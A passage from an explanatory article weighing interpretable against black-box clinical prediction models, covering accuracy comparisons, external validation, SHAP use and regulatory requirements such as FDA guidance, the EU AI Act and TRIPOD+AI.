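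The exception for fairness would rule out REFINE more clearly. If a clinic used REFINE's forecasts to allocate a few therapy places, patients could reasonably ask how age and sex affected the decision, but the coefficient matrix has no row for either.

### Whether flexible models predict better

Much of the dispute rests on the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results revealed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. But she limits her claim to comparisons made "after preprocessing". REFINE's preprocessor is itself a forest, so REFINE's accuracy is not evidence that simple models are enough.

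The classic evidence in medicine is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues of 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning, drawn from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by an amount equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage may therefore have come from careless testing.

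That review predates the current generation of models. Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, reviewed 47 studies of type 2 diabetes published in 2025 and 2026. Boosted trees were the main or best model in 13 of them, and older methods such as logistic regression in 11. An additive model matched a random forest in the pneumonia study described earlier, and two of the diabetes studies allow a similar comparison:

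| Task | Readable model | AUC | Flexible model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg and foot complications in diabetic nerve damage | Logistic regression | 0.804 | Super Learner | 0.845 |
| Impaired glucose tolerance in older men | Logistic regression | 0.973 | Random forest | 0.960 |

The first row is good evidence that flexibility can help. Super Learner combines several models, and its advantage among 48,209 patients is larger than chance would easily explain. The study also appears to be the only one, of the eight that Orozco-Romero and colleagues assessed closely, that they found to be of low concern in every respect. But it compared Super Learner with a plain regression, and a GAM might have closed part of the gap.

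Flexible models can also lose their advantage on new patients. In a South Korean study of diabetic kidney disease, XGBoost was slightly better on the developers' own data, but penalised linear models did better in external validation. Eight studies in the review reported both an internal and an external AUC for the same model. The external AUC was lower in six of them, and the median change was about −0.03, so moving a model to a different hospital can affect its performance as much as changing the algorithm.

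Pretrained networks for tables may still improve on interpretable models when datasets are small. One such network, TabICL, gained almost nothing over the explainable boosting machine in the cardiovascular study, but that study had a great many respondents. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that another, TabPFN, beat tuned boosted trees on general benchmarks with up to 10,000 rows. Most psychiatric studies are smaller than that. Strobl's design could use such a network in place of the forest without changing the printed coefficient matrix, because REFINE calculates the matrix before training the preprocessor.

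The information available to a model often matters more than the algorithm. In the diabetes review, models limited to survey answers had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.82, while those with laboratory results or long medical records reached 0.85 to 0.97. These studies predicted different outcomes in different populations, so the ranges aren't directly comparable. For the same reason, Orozco-Romero and colleagues warn that the popularity of boosted trees isn't evidence that they are better.

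A black box won't necessarily predict better than an interpretable model when the data is a table with a few dozen meaningful inputs. A developer can test this by fitting a GAM and a black box to the same patients and comparing them on patients from another hospital. Images and long texts are different, as Babic and colleagues accept, because simple models of raw pixels or words may lose much more accuracy.

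### How often studies explain and how often they check

After-the-fact explanation methods dominate current clinical AI, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*. In the diabetes review, 22 of the 47 studies used SHAP and one used LIME, mostly to rank the inputs after training. Orozco-Romero and colleagues don't say how many of the 22 checked whether the rankings matched what the model computed.

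Only 11 of the 47 studies validated their model on an independent group of patients, half as many as used SHAP. Critics of SHAP recommend this external validation instead. Only eight studies evaluated a conventional test, an established risk score or a clinical reference model in their own patients, so most of the studies can't show that their model improves on what doctors already have.

Broader reviews also find that explanations get little checking. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, introduce a review that found gaps in how 36 studies validated and reported explanations. They caution that accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients are separate properties, and that evidence of one can't substitute for evidence of the others. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning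 for Cancer Imaging* describes explanation methods in that field as unstable, only partly faithful to the model and insufficiently validated in clinics.

One project in the diabetes review did measure patient outcomes. Thirty-eight Italian clinics added an XGBoost model to their records system to predict complications of diabetes. Among patients who received a score, the share with well-controlled blood sugar rose by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points among controls. This is closer to what Babic and colleagues ask for than another AUC would be. But the system only alerted doctors that a score was available, so the patients who got one may also have had more attentive doctors, and a randomised trial would settle whether that explains the difference.

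### What the rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to describe the inputs, logic, data and validation results in plain language.

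A black box that fails this condition can still reach the market as a regulated device. Babic and colleagues observe that a substantial share of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 2021 were black boxes. Most had entered through a route that requires similarity to an existing device but usually not a clinical trial. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, add that the decision-support guidance wasn't written with large pretrained models in mind.

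REFINE's coefficient matrix would be a weak basis for claiming the exemption because it leaves out the forest. A GAM's curves would be a stronger basis.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. The article doesn't prescribe a type of model or set a test for whether an explanation is faithful, so a hospital could receive SHAP charts that nobody had compared with the model. Rudin criticised the EU's earlier data protection law for a similar gap, because in her reading it left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete.

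TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, covers both regression and machine learning. It doesn't require a readable model, but researchers following it should provide the full model, for example as a formula or code, so that others can make predictions for new patients. Printing only REFINE's coefficient matrix would not be enough, because calculating a forecast also requires the forest.
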